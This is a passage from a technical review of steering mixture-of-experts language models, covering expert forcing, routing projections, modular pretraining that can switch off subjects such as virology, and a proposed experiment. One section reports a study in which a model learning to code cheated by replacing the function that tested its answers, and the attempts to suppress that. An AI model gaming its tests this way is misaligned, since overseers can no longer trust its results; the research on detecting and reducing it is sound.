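| 0 | (2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 0.2) | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | (2.0, 1.6, 1.9, 1.0) | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | (2.0, 1.3, 2.5, 2.2) | 3 and 4 |

The layer switches experts at steering strengths of 1 and 4.5. Its output changes smoothly between those points, but at a strength of 1, about 43 per cent of the mixture suddenly comes from a different expert. Jumps should be smaller in a model that runs eight experts per layer, because the expert that drops out usually has a low weight, but they can occur in dozens of layers.

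In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) argue that steering should avoid switching experts. They found that routing depends more on what a request is about than on how the model responds to it. Rewording coding requests so that the model would refuse them barely changed which experts ran, whereas replacing them with translation requests changed it a lot. A model can therefore respond differently while using much the same experts, and an edit that also switches experts may disrupt how the model processes the request.

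Their method removes the part of the steering vector that the router can detect. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of *W*, the edit becomes

$$v' = v - QQ^{\top}v, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Wv' = 0.$$

If a router reads only the first two of three numbers, removing the part of the vector (3, 4, 5) that it reads leaves (0, 0, 5). In Qwen3-30B-A3B, activations have 2,048 numbers and the router has 128 rows, so there are at least 1,920 dimensions that the router doesn't read. The edit can still affect routers in later layers. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the model once without steering, store the activations that reach selected routers, and then remove any change from those activations that the routers would read when the model is steered.

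Across six MoE models, the method raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 41.0 to 58.6 per cent. On CounterFact, which tests whether an edit can make a model prefer a false fact to the true one, success rose from 16.8 to 96.3 per cent. The starting figures appear to be for unsteered models. If so, the gains include the effect of the steering vector itself, and it is unclear how much the projection contributed.

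Neither test involved a topic, and for topics the opposite may be true. If routing depends on subject matter, text about bridges normally uses somewhat different experts from a soup recipe. An engineer who steers the recipe towards bridges but keeps its original routing may leave the experts useful for bridges switched off. The projection could also remove much of a topic direction, since the router responds partly to topic.

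An older experiment did the opposite by moving activations towards particular experts. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) used a GPT-2 model with 2,048 experts in every layer, and added the centre vector of a chosen expert to each token's activation just before the MoE layer. Some experts made the model write about climate change, police brutality or foreign politics. But the researchers picked these examples by hand, and many other experts had no such clear effect.

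### Forcing experts in or out

An engineer can also leave the activation alone and edit the router's scores. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, do this with a method called SteerMoE. It puts an expert just above the best score in the layer or just below the worst:

$$\text{in:}\quad r_j \leftarrow \max_i r_i + \varepsilon, \qquad\qquad \text{out:}\quad r_j \leftarrow \min_i r_i - \varepsilon,$$

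where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01. The layer then picks its top *k* experts and computes their weights as usual. In the example above, forcing the fourth expert in raises its score from 0.2 to 2.01, so it runs alongside the first, each with about half the weight. Forcing the first expert out lowers its score to 0.19, and the second and third run with weights of 0.57 and 0.43.

Fayyaz and colleagues choose which experts to edit by comparing how often each one runs on two sets of texts. An expert that runs on 30 per cent of the tokens in one set and 10 per cent in the other gets a score of 0.2, and the method edits the experts with the largest differences. In one experiment, both sets contained the same questions, but only one set also included documents with the answers. The researchers counted how often each expert ran on the question tokens, then steered the models towards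 the experts that were more active when a document was present.

This made models rely more on the document, raising accuracy on tests of faithfulness by up to 27 per cent. Given a document that credits the iPod to Google, Qwen3 answered "Apple" before steering and "Google" afterwards. Steering presumably changed which source the model used without erasing the stored fact that Apple made the iPod. Scores on an ordinary reading test stayed about the same.

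In Qwen3, the researchers switched off 500 of 6,144 experts and forced none in. In Mixtral, they switched off 100 of 256 and forced in 10. They found that forcing experts in harms fluency more than switching them off, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to amplify a topic rather than suppress one. A forced expert runs at every token, even where it is useless, and takes weight from the others. When an expert is switched off, the layer can use the next-ranked expert instead.

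#### Shortening a model's reasoning

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, used the same operation to stop reasoning models from repeatedly checking their answers. A language model labelled each sentence of the models' reasoning as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. The researchers then looked for experts that run more often during one kind of sentence than overall.

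They chose which experts to edit, and how many, using separate development problems. Across four models and four benchmarks, the edits reduced the number of generated tokens by a median of 30.4 per cent, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 percentage points. Editing the same number of randomly chosen experts made the answers longer in 14 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs. Steering saved more tokens than a prompt asking for concise reasoning in all 16.

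All the chosen edits suppressed planning. On 100 mathematics problems, suppressing planning experts in Qwen3 cut the number of tokens by 22 per cent, while suppressing reflection experts increased it by 5 per cent and suppressing execution experts by 52 per cent. Most planning sentences came after the model had already found an answer, and they started another round of checking ("Alternatively, let me compute it directly").

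To test this explanation, the researchers restarted a newer Qwen model from 314 points that came after its first answer, with and without suppressing its planning experts. Without suppression, 23 of the next plans wrapped up and 23 tried a new angle. With suppression, 68 wrapped up and 11 tried a new angle. These counts leave out plans that did neither.

In another test on 100 problems, steering this model only after its first answer raised accuracy from 84 to 97 per cent. On the full benchmark, steering it throughout changed accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the large rise may come mainly from answers that would otherwise have hit the token limit. *Routes of Reasoning* describes the benefit as efficiency and reports that boosting the experts for a behaviour did not reliably make answers more accurate.

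### Forcing a topic's experts to run

In *What MoE Routing Controls* (November 2026), Athmaram, Rao and Ma tested whether forcing a model to use particular experts can change the topic of its text. They ran Chinese words about religion through Qwen3-30B-A3B and noted which expert the router ranked first most often in each layer. Then they added 8 to that expert's score in 16 middle layers while the model continued neutral English prompts such as "Let me tell you about". Chinese and English words share no tokens, so any rise in English religious words could not come from repeating the words used to choose the experts.

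The edit for religion made religious words about seven times as probable as forcing a random expert in each layer did, but the generated text hardly changed. A similar edit for money also made money words more probable, but they remained about 1 per cent of the generated words.

Steering format gave a very different result. The model uses different experts for a colon in computer code than for a colon in a clock time. When the researchers forced it to use the clock-time experts after a colon in code, digits rose from 9 to 79 per cent of the characters written. Steering only the first four tokens raised the share to 60 per cent. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats persist because one digit makes the next more likely, while topic words don't reinforce themselves in this way.

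A simpler explanation may be that the religion edit was too weak to start the text on the topic. The edit raised the probability of religious words from 0.12 to 0.83 per cent per token. At that rate, a passage of 20 tokens would contain a religious word only about 15 per cent of the time, even with steering at every token. For clock times, an edit of the same strength in the same layers raised the probability of the relevant tokens to 46 per cent. If the religion edit was too weak, the experiment can't show whether the topic would have sustained itself.

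The edit could not easily have been made stronger. It raised the top expert's weight from its normal value of about 0.42 to about 0.96, leaving almost nothing for the other seven. With the weight set to 0.42, religious words were still 3.45 times as likely as in the unsteered model, but the effect disappeared at an equal share of one eighth. The choice of expert also mattered, since giving random experts the same range of weights did not make religious words more likely.

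Of nine topics, the edits worked best for religion and money. They had a weak effect for law and no reliable effect for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time. In other models, the religion edit multiplied the probability by 3.2 (Qwen1.5-MoE), 1.3 (OLMoE) and 0.2 (DeepSeek-V2-Lite), so in DeepSeek it was worse than a random edit. For steering an MoE model toward a topic such as bridges, an ordinary feature direction is probably a better first choice.

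### Models built from very small experts

These results may be weak partly because an ordinary expert is a large network that serves many purposes. Two groups trained models with much smaller experts and got clearer control over them.

#### Control by category

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) used models with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert detects one direction in the activation and writes along another, much like a single neuron. The router places the token and all the experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and runs the four experts nearest in angle to the token.

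The researchers compared each expert's output direction with the model's vocabulary to find out what the expert does. One expert favours "before", "after" and "prior", and another favours the names of European capitals. By their count, about 15 per cent of the experts have a single clear meaning. The researchers steered the model by moving each token's position towards a chosen expert.

Across 44 prompts, steering towards an expert for time words raised their probability by a median of 321 per cent. The increase was 56 per cent for place words, 19 per cent for law, 18 per cent for science and 3 per cent for social words. Switching off one expert lowered the probability of time words by 33.7 per cent and of place words by 23.2 per cent on relevant prompts, while switching off random experts made no difference. Switching off the expert chosen for number words had no effect because the model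 rarely ran it on those prompts.

They also steered towards two categories at once.

| Experts | Effect alone (%) | Effect together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place, both in layer 4 | +567 and +44 | +41 and +35 |
| Time in layer 4, numbers in layer 7 | +567 and +19 | +513 and +18 |

The two effects nearly added up when the experts were in different layers, but when they were in the same layer the effects interfered and the time effect almost vanished. Ternovtsii and Bilak say this happens because moving a token towards one expert changes its distance from every other expert in the layer. An engineer steering towards both bridges and history would do better to use experts in different layers, though the evidence for this rule is only two pairs.

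These models have only 76 to 84 million parameters, and the researchers trained them on Wikipedia articles. The researchers measured the probability of particular words, so the results show control over word choice but provide little evidence about knowledge.

#### Switching off a subject

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, measured exam scores by subject as a proxy for knowledge. Their models have 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so the model assembles each expert from two parts, with 512 versions of each part (512 × 512 = 262,144). On general benchmarks, the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet scored slightly below a dense model of similar size.

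The researchers assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other. On average, about 2.2 per cent of experts qualified for each subject. The researchers then switched off one subject's experts at a time and tested the model on MMLU questions in all 14 subjects. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of these subjects.

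| Subject of the questions | Its own experts off | Another subject's experts off (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | −5.5 | −0.7 |
| Biology | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| Business | −4.6 | −0.7 |
| Mathematics | −3.1 | −0.5 |
| History | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| Physics | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Law | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Averaged over all 14 subjects, switching off a subject's own experts lowered accuracy on that subject by 2.7 points, while switching off another subject's experts lowered it by 0.2 points. The model scored only about 35 per cent on MMLU to begin with, not far above chance, so accuracy had little room to fall. The effects were larger in a version trained on computer code. Switching off its Python experts lowered the share of programming problems solved in at least one of 100 attempts by 30.6 points for Python and by 1.1 points on average for five other languages.

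The same procedure was much less selective in OLMoE, an ordinary MoE model with 64 experts per layer. None of its experts met the criterion for any subject, so Park and colleagues switched off the most active ones. Switching off those most active for chemistry lowered accuracy on biology questions more (by 6.7 points) than switching off those most active for biology did (1.7 points). They also tried suppressing SAE features in a Gemma 2 model, where accuracy fell by similar amounts whichever subject they suppressed. They attribute this general loss to the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. Adding the reconstruction error back, as Templeton and colleagues did, would avoid most of the loss, so the comparison is unfair to SAEs.

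Of the models here, Monet comes closest to having a separate switch for each subject. Switching off an expert may not erase the knowledge, though, because it removes only one combination of two parts, and both parts stay in use in hundreds of other experts. A retraining test like Deeb and Roger's would show how much knowledge remains. The experiment also worsened the model's performance on chosen subjects but never improved it.

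### Better answers from the same weights

*CorrSteer* showed that steering can make dense models more accurate too, but an MoE model offers another way to improve accuracy. It may store a fact or skill in an expert that the router fails to select, and running that expert could improve the answer without changing any weights.

Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *C3PO*, tried to pick better mixtures of experts for each test question. They start from a reference set of other questions that the model answered correctly, and find the ones most similar to the new question. The simpler version of the method averages the expert weights that the model used on those neighbours. If one neighbour has a similarity of 0.8 and gave an expert a weight of 0.6, and another has a similarity of 0.4 and gave it 0.3, the average is

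$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3}{0.8 + 0.4} = 0.5.$$

The method then mixes this with the router's own weight. The stronger version uses gradient descent to find expert weights that work well on the neighbours, then applies them to the new question. Both versions need to adjust only the weights at the last token in the last five layers, for about 20 experts per layer. The results are average accuracies on six benchmarks, in per cent.

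| Method | OLMoE | DeepSeekMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Similar solved questions in the prompt | 73.7 | 69.5 |
| Average of the neighbours' expert weights | 76.9 | 72.5 |
| Expert weights trained on the neighbours | 79.2 | 74.4 |
| Expert weights trained on the correct answer | 85.2 | 80.8 |

The second row, where the model also gets solved examples, is the right baseline. The gain over this baseline is about 5 points, roughly half the gain over the unchanged model. Training on the neighbours also takes extra computation for every question.

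Li and colleagues use the last row to argue that ordinary routers leave a gap of 10 to 20 per cent. This probably overstates the routers' faults, because adjusting a hundred numbers after seeing the correct answer can push a model towards that answer even if its original choice of experts was good.

OLMoE improved by 10.5 points on WinoGrande, compared with 7.7 on MMLU. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to and has no subject matter to favour, so the gains don't seem to come from favouring a topic. They come from adjusting only the last token in the last layers, which suggests that much of the benefit lies in how the model turns what it has computed into an answer. A later method, *Rewiring Experts on the Fly*, needs no reference set and adjusts the routing during generation, using only the text so far.

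#### Strengthening two experts

In *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for experts that run when a model begins its reasoning. They ranked experts by how closely their use coincided with the marker that opens the reasoning, and penalised those whose use also coincided with the end of the reasoning or the word "Alternatively". Whenever the model selected one of the top two experts, they multiplied that expert's weight by 64.

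In DeepSeek-R1, this raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 73.3 to 83.3 per cent, and on the 2025 competition from 63.3 to 73.3 per cent. Each competition has 30 problems, so each gain is three more correct answers. The 2024 gain is also biased, because the researchers chose the multiplier and the number of experts using the 2024 problems. Qwen3-235B's accuracy stayed at 86.7 per cent on the 2024 competition, and it solved two more problems on the 2025 competition.

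The results across multipliers also look noisy. With the same two experts, accuracy was 83.3 per cent at a multiplier of 4, 73.3 at 8 and 80.0 at 16. With two random experts, accuracy was 76.7 per cent at the best setting. The method may well help, but 60 problems are too few to show how much.

The researchers also chose experts separately for each science and tested them on the other sciences, so the results can be checked for an effect of topic. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

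| Experts chosen on | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 91.9 | 49.5 | 79.0 |
| Mathematics or physics (the same pair) | 83.3 | 89.5 | 50.4 | 79.0 |
| Chemistry | 80.0 | 95.4 | 52.7 | 68.4 |
| Biology | 73.3 | 93.0 | 47.3 | 73.9 |

The table gives no evidence that the gains depend on matching experts to the subject. If strengthening a subject's experts gave the model better access to its knowledge of that subject, each pair should help most with its own questions. But the biology pair lowered accuracy in biology, and the physics pair lowered accuracy in physics. The chemistry pair did better in chemistry than the other pairs did, but it helped more with mathematics and physics than with chemistry. Some of these differences are only a question or two.

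*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) makes the strongest claim that matching experts to a question's domain helps. Its method steers a model towards a domain's experts without any training, and the paper reports that this consistently beats both the unsteered model and fine-tuning. To attribute the gain to the domain, a researcher would have to strengthen another domain's experts by the same amount and find a smaller gain on the same questions. If physics experts help with law questions as much as law experts do, the edit has improved how the model answers in general, and an engineer could get the same benefit without choosing a domain.

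## Making experts from differently skewed checkpoints

Experts in an ordinary MoE model divide up the work in ways that nobody chose. The skewed-expert proposal would choose the division in advance, by changing features while the model is still in training:

1. Train a dense model up to some checkpoint and make four copies of it.
2. In each copy, change the strength of a different topic feature, such as biology in one and law in another.
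3. Continue training all the copies on general text, with the edits in place.
4. Remove the edits. In every layer, put the copies' MLPs side by side as experts, average the other weights, and add a router.
5. Train the joined model a little longer, so that the router learns which expert to use.

At best, this would produce a biology expert and a law expert without anyone having to sort the training text by subject. Nobody appears to have tested it.

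There is a reason to expect little from it. As the experiments on training under an edit suggest, adding a constant vector mostly changes topic preference, and often in the opposite direction to the edit. Suppose the four MLPs end up differing only in a constant, so that expert *j* computes $E(h) + b_j$. Since the router's weights $g_j$ add up to 1, the joined layer gives

$$\sum_j g_j\,\big(E(h) + b_j\big) = E(h) + \sum_j g_j b_j.$$

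This is the original MLP plus a steering vector that depends on the context. The model would run several nearly identical experts per token to get an effect that a small gate could provide. The last training step could still make the experts differ more, but it could also do that starting from four identical copies.

The proposal therefore depends on step 3 producing copies that know different things. Researchers have tried the other steps with copies trained on different data.

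### Joining specialists that trained apart

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, made three copies of Llama 2 7B and trained them separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They used the MLPs of these copies and of the original model as four experts, averaged the other weights, and trained the combined model on a mixture of all the data. The router sent each token to two experts.

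| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 7B | 40.7 |
| Dense model, same data | 44.5 |
| Four identical copies joined first, same data | 46.3 |
| Four identical copies joined first, similar compute | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 47.9 |

The fourth row is the fairest comparison, and Branch-Train-MiX leads by only 0.6 points there. Training the copies separately required much less communication between machines, so Branch-Train-MiX processed about twice as many tokens with slightly less compute. Much of its benefit therefore comes from faster training.

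The specialists differed a great deal before they were joined. The mathematics copy's accuracy on school problems rose from 14.7 to 39.5 per cent, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5 to 37.1. Freezing the experts' MLPs during the final training made almost no difference, so most of what the experts contributed was already in those MLPs. But when the researchers cut the MLPs into pieces and built each expert from pieces of all four, the average score on a smaller set of tests fell from 34.7 to 22.2.

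*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to train on everyone's data together at the end, so that organisations could contribute experts without sharing their text. Each contributor starts from the same public 7-billion-parameter model and builds a layer with two experts, both copied from the public MLP. The contributor trains one copy on its own data and keeps the other copy and the attention layers frozen. Every new expert therefore learns to work alongside the same frozen expert.

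The router matrix is assembled in a similar way, by stacking one row from each expert when the experts are joined. Each row starts as the average embedding of some of the contributor's documents and is then trained along with the expert.

With seven specialised datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks. The public model averaged 42.4, and the best earlier way of combining separately trained models averaged 47.6. The abstract reports a relative improvement of 41 per cent, but these averages give 24 per cent. In a test with three specialised datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while an ordinary MoE model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same training compute and 51.5 with twice as much. In a version without the optional final tuning of the router, training the experts without the frozen partner lowered the score from 46.7 to 38.8.

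Someone testing the skewed-expert proposal could borrow both ideas. They would train each skewed copy beside a frozen unskewed one and initialize the copy's router row with the topic's feature direction, so that the biology expert's score would start high on biology text. However, FlexOlmo's gains came from new data. In the smaller test, its mathematics score rose from 8.1 to 50.7 because one expert had trained on mathematics.

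Averaging the shared weights can work poorly when the copies have diverged. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) averaged whole models and found that no mixing ratio of two sharply specialised models matched both specialists, while models trained on mixed data combined well over a wide range of ratios. Skewed copies that train on the same general text should therefore be easy to average, though partly because they may be too similar to be worth combining. Freezing the shared weights avoids this problem but can make the experts significantly worse, as *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found when it extended FlexOlmo's approach to post-training and kept all shared layers frozen.

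### Choosing where a subject is stored

Gradient routing can place knowledge within a single network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let every part of the model help with a prediction but allow only chosen parts to learn from it. With a mask *m* of ones and zeros, they replace an activation *h* by

$$h' = m \odot h + (1-m) \odot \mathrm{stop}(h),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number, and stop(*h*) has the same value as *h* but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to *h*, so the prediction is unchanged. During learning, the gradient passes only where the mask is 1.

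In one of their experiments, they built a steering direction into a 303-million-parameter model during pretraining. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California. The dimension was also aligned with the output vectors for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not singled out.

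Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". Once the chosen region has learned something useful, it also helps to predict similar text, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. In the one-number model of training under an edit, the added vector likewise supplies what the weights would otherwise have learned. Gradient routing is a more plausible way to divide up knowledge, though, because a region with its own weights can also store facts, while a constant vector can supply only the topic.

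#### Modules for separate subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used this idea to make subjects removable. They add small modules to every MLP layer, one for each sensitive subject, and call the method GRAM. With $m_i$ equal to 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off, the layer computes

$$y = E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h).$$

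On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, while the core learns from it only part of the time (half, in the main experiment). On general text, the core always learns, and a random module sometimes runs too so that the core learns to work with a module present. Data labels determine which module to use, so there is no learned router.

The researchers scored each model by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same prediction loss. A score of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through training. On children's stories sorted by topic, a 26-million-parameter model scored 0.95 on topics whose modules were on, while models trained from scratch on filtered data scored 0.96. With one topic's module off, the model scored 0.61 on that topic,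 compared with 0.65 for filtering.

They repeated the work with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size, and the gap between retained and removed subjects widened as the models grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each. Switching on all four modules together did not reduce performance on virology, although the model had never been trained that way.

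The most relevant test for the skewed-expert proposal left half the training data unlabelled. GRAM ran and trained every module on the unlabelled text. The score on removed subjects was then 0.60, compared with 0.85 when the researchers filtered out only the labelled examples. An engineer could therefore get specialised modules without labelling all the text by subject, though a good share of it would still need labels.

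These modules made subjects separable but didn't make the model better at them, since a score near 1 means performance only matched that of ordinary training. Roland and colleagues measured prediction loss rather than answers to questions, and they don't yet know how instruction tuning would affect the separation.

### Letting a direction do the sorting

If a feature direction could be used to detect a subject, it might replace the labels. An experiment on the open model Qwen3-4B tried this with cheating instead of a subject. The model was learning to solve programming problems but could cheat by replacing the function that tested its answers. The experimenter computed a difference-of-means direction from about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions, then used it to choose which examples would train a disposable adapter, a small set of added weights deleted at the end.

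In the first version of the experiment, cheating fell from 32.3 per cent to zero, but a steering vector built from texts about vampires and werewolves worked just as well. To speed up training, the experimenter had added cheating solutions from another source to the model's own solutions, so even an irrelevant vector could separate the two. When all the solutions came from the model, none of the steering vectors was accurate enough to sort them. The best scored below 0.5 out of 1 on a measure that heavily penalises false alarms.

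A second approach skipped the sorting. The experimenter started one adapter from the cheating direction and another from its opposite, trained both on all the data, and deleted the first. This cut the cheating rate from 52.9 to 19.5 per cent. However, swapping the starting directions also cut it, to about 22 per cent, so the direction itself may have contributed little.

Topics should be easier to sort than cheating, because text about biology differs from text about law in much of its vocabulary. But if a direction sorts text reliably, an engineer can use the feature as a detector to label the training data for GRAM or Branch-Train-MiX, with no need to change its strength.

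*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) also produces subject specialists, but without labels or feature directions. It relies on the fact that a document usually stays on one subject. For each document, the router averages its expert scores over all the tokens and picks a pool of experts, and every token must use experts from that pool. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens, the experts grouped by subjects such as health and US politics, whereas those of an ordinary MoE model grouped by things like prepositions and proper names.

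EMO's experts specialise by subject. Keeping only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject lowered EMO's accuracy by about 1 point, compared with more than 10 for the ordinary model. With all experts, EMO scored slightly higher than the ordinary model on MMLU (42.8 against 42.4) but 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four other sets of tests.

### Load balancing against specialisation

Left to itself, a router may send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others untrained. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven use. With $f_i$ for the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, $P_i$ for its average routing probability and *n* for the number of experts, a common form is

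$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = n \sum_i f_i P_i.$$

For two experts used equally, this is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1. If one expert gets 90 per cent of both the tokens and the probability, it rises to 2 × (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.64.

The penalty can make it harder for an expert to specialise in a narrow subject. Suppose four experts must each handle a quarter of the tokens, with one expert per token, and biology makes up 2 per cent of the text. Even if the biology expert gets every biology token, 92 per cent of what it processes will be about something else. But when Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed the penalty, the router stopped using the code expert, and accuracy on a programming test fell from 27.4 to 19.5 per cent, although accuracy on school mathematics rose from 29.8 to 34.6 per cent.

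*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos et al., April 2026) measured this conflict using Wikipedia articles in eight languages, each with a distinct script or vocabulary. Routing purity, its measure of specialisation, is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts. An expert with 70 Thai tokens and 30 Hindi ones has a purity of 0.7.

When the penalty applied to each sequence separately, increasing balance reduced purity. This makes sense because a Thai article can use all the experts equally only if some of its tokens go to experts for other languages. Balancing over many sequences reduced this conflict, since different articles could then use different experts. The choice of balancing method mattered much less than the number of sequences. In a larger, 9.6-billion-parameter model, balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 lowered the prediction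 loss, most of all on specialised text such as scientific papers.

The study also somewhat supports the proposal's aim. A router that assigned about half the tokens by language, and learned where to send the rest, had a lower loss than any fully learned router. Assigning every token by language was worse than learning the routing, probably because numbers and punctuation don't belong to any one language. Subjects overlap far more than languages with different scripts do, so the best share of tokens to assign by subject may be much smaller.

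### Moving from a dense model to an MoE model

The proposal creates its experts in dense copies and then moves them into an MoE model, but the two kinds of model may organise knowledge differently during training. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at each checkpoint of the dense OLMo 7B and the MoE model OLMoE for the neurons that most increased the probability of the right answer on 906 word pairs, such as countries and their capitals.

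In OLMoE, the overlap between the top 1 per cent of MLP neurons at neighbouring checkpoints reached 44.2 per cent by the end of training, counting the neurons in both sets as a share of those in either. In OLMo, it peaked at 10.2 per cent and fell to 4.9 per cent. The division of importance between layers also settled within the first 100,000 steps in OLMoE, about 8 per cent of its training, but kept shifting in OLMo.

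If dense models in general behave like OLMo, a skew introduced at an early checkpoint may not stay in the same neurons until the copies are joined. Making the copies later, or joining them soon after the edit, would reduce this risk. But the two models also differ in training data, size and number of layers, so the comparison can't show that the MoE design caused the difference.

### The missing experiment

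A fair test would extend the test for a single edited model, using the same starting checkpoint, total compute and training text for every run. For four subjects, researchers could split the text into four parts and train four kinds of copies.

| Kind of copies | Text for each copy | Edit during training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-skewed | A random quarter | Along one subject's direction |
| Random-direction | A random quarter | Along a random direction, same size |
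| Unskewed | A random quarter | None |
| Data-skewed | Sorted by subject | None |

The feature-skewed copies should come in two versions, one with the direction added and one with it subtracted, because the after-effect can be the opposite of the edit. The researchers would join each set of four in the same way, computing the penalty for uneven use of the experts over many sequences. They would also build an MoE model from four identical copies and train it on all the text together. This baseline is essential because in Branch-Train-MiX it came within 0.6 points of the specialists.

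Before joining anything, the researchers should test every copy on questions about every subject, once with its edit on and once with it off. The questions should again include invented facts, spread evenly over the random quarters of the training text. Let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy of copy *i* on subject *j*, and $U_j$ the average accuracy of the unskewed copies on that subject. With $G_{ij} = A_{ij} - U_j$ for the gain, the specialisation of a set of copies is

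$$S = \frac{1}{4}\sum_i \Big( G_{ii} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq i} G_{ij} \Big).$$

If every copy gains 3 points on its own subject and loses 1 point on each of the others, *S* is 4. A copy whose scores rise or fall equally on every subject adds nothing to *S*.

If *S* is clearly positive with the edits on but near zero with them off, the edits affected how the copies used their knowledge but left no lasting difference in that knowledge. If the random-direction copies do as well as the feature-skewed ones after joining, any benefit comes from variety among the experts rather than the chosen subjects. If the feature-skewed copies specialise but the data-skewed ones do better, the method is useful only where sorting text is impractical, and there it would have to compete with EMO, which also needs no sorting.

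Detecting small differences would take many questions. For two models that each get about half the answers right, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.5/n}$ with *n* questions. Reducing it to 0.3 points, half the margin in Branch-Train-MiX, would take about 56,000 questions. Giving both models the same questions reduces that number, but the researchers would also need several training runs to rule out luck.

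Testing the copies before joining them can save most of the compute. The strongest evidence against the proposal would be that, with the edits off, the feature-skewed copies have an *S* no higher than that of the random-direction copies, for both signs and several strengths. The router would then have no subject specialists to choose between, and there would be little point in building the joined model.
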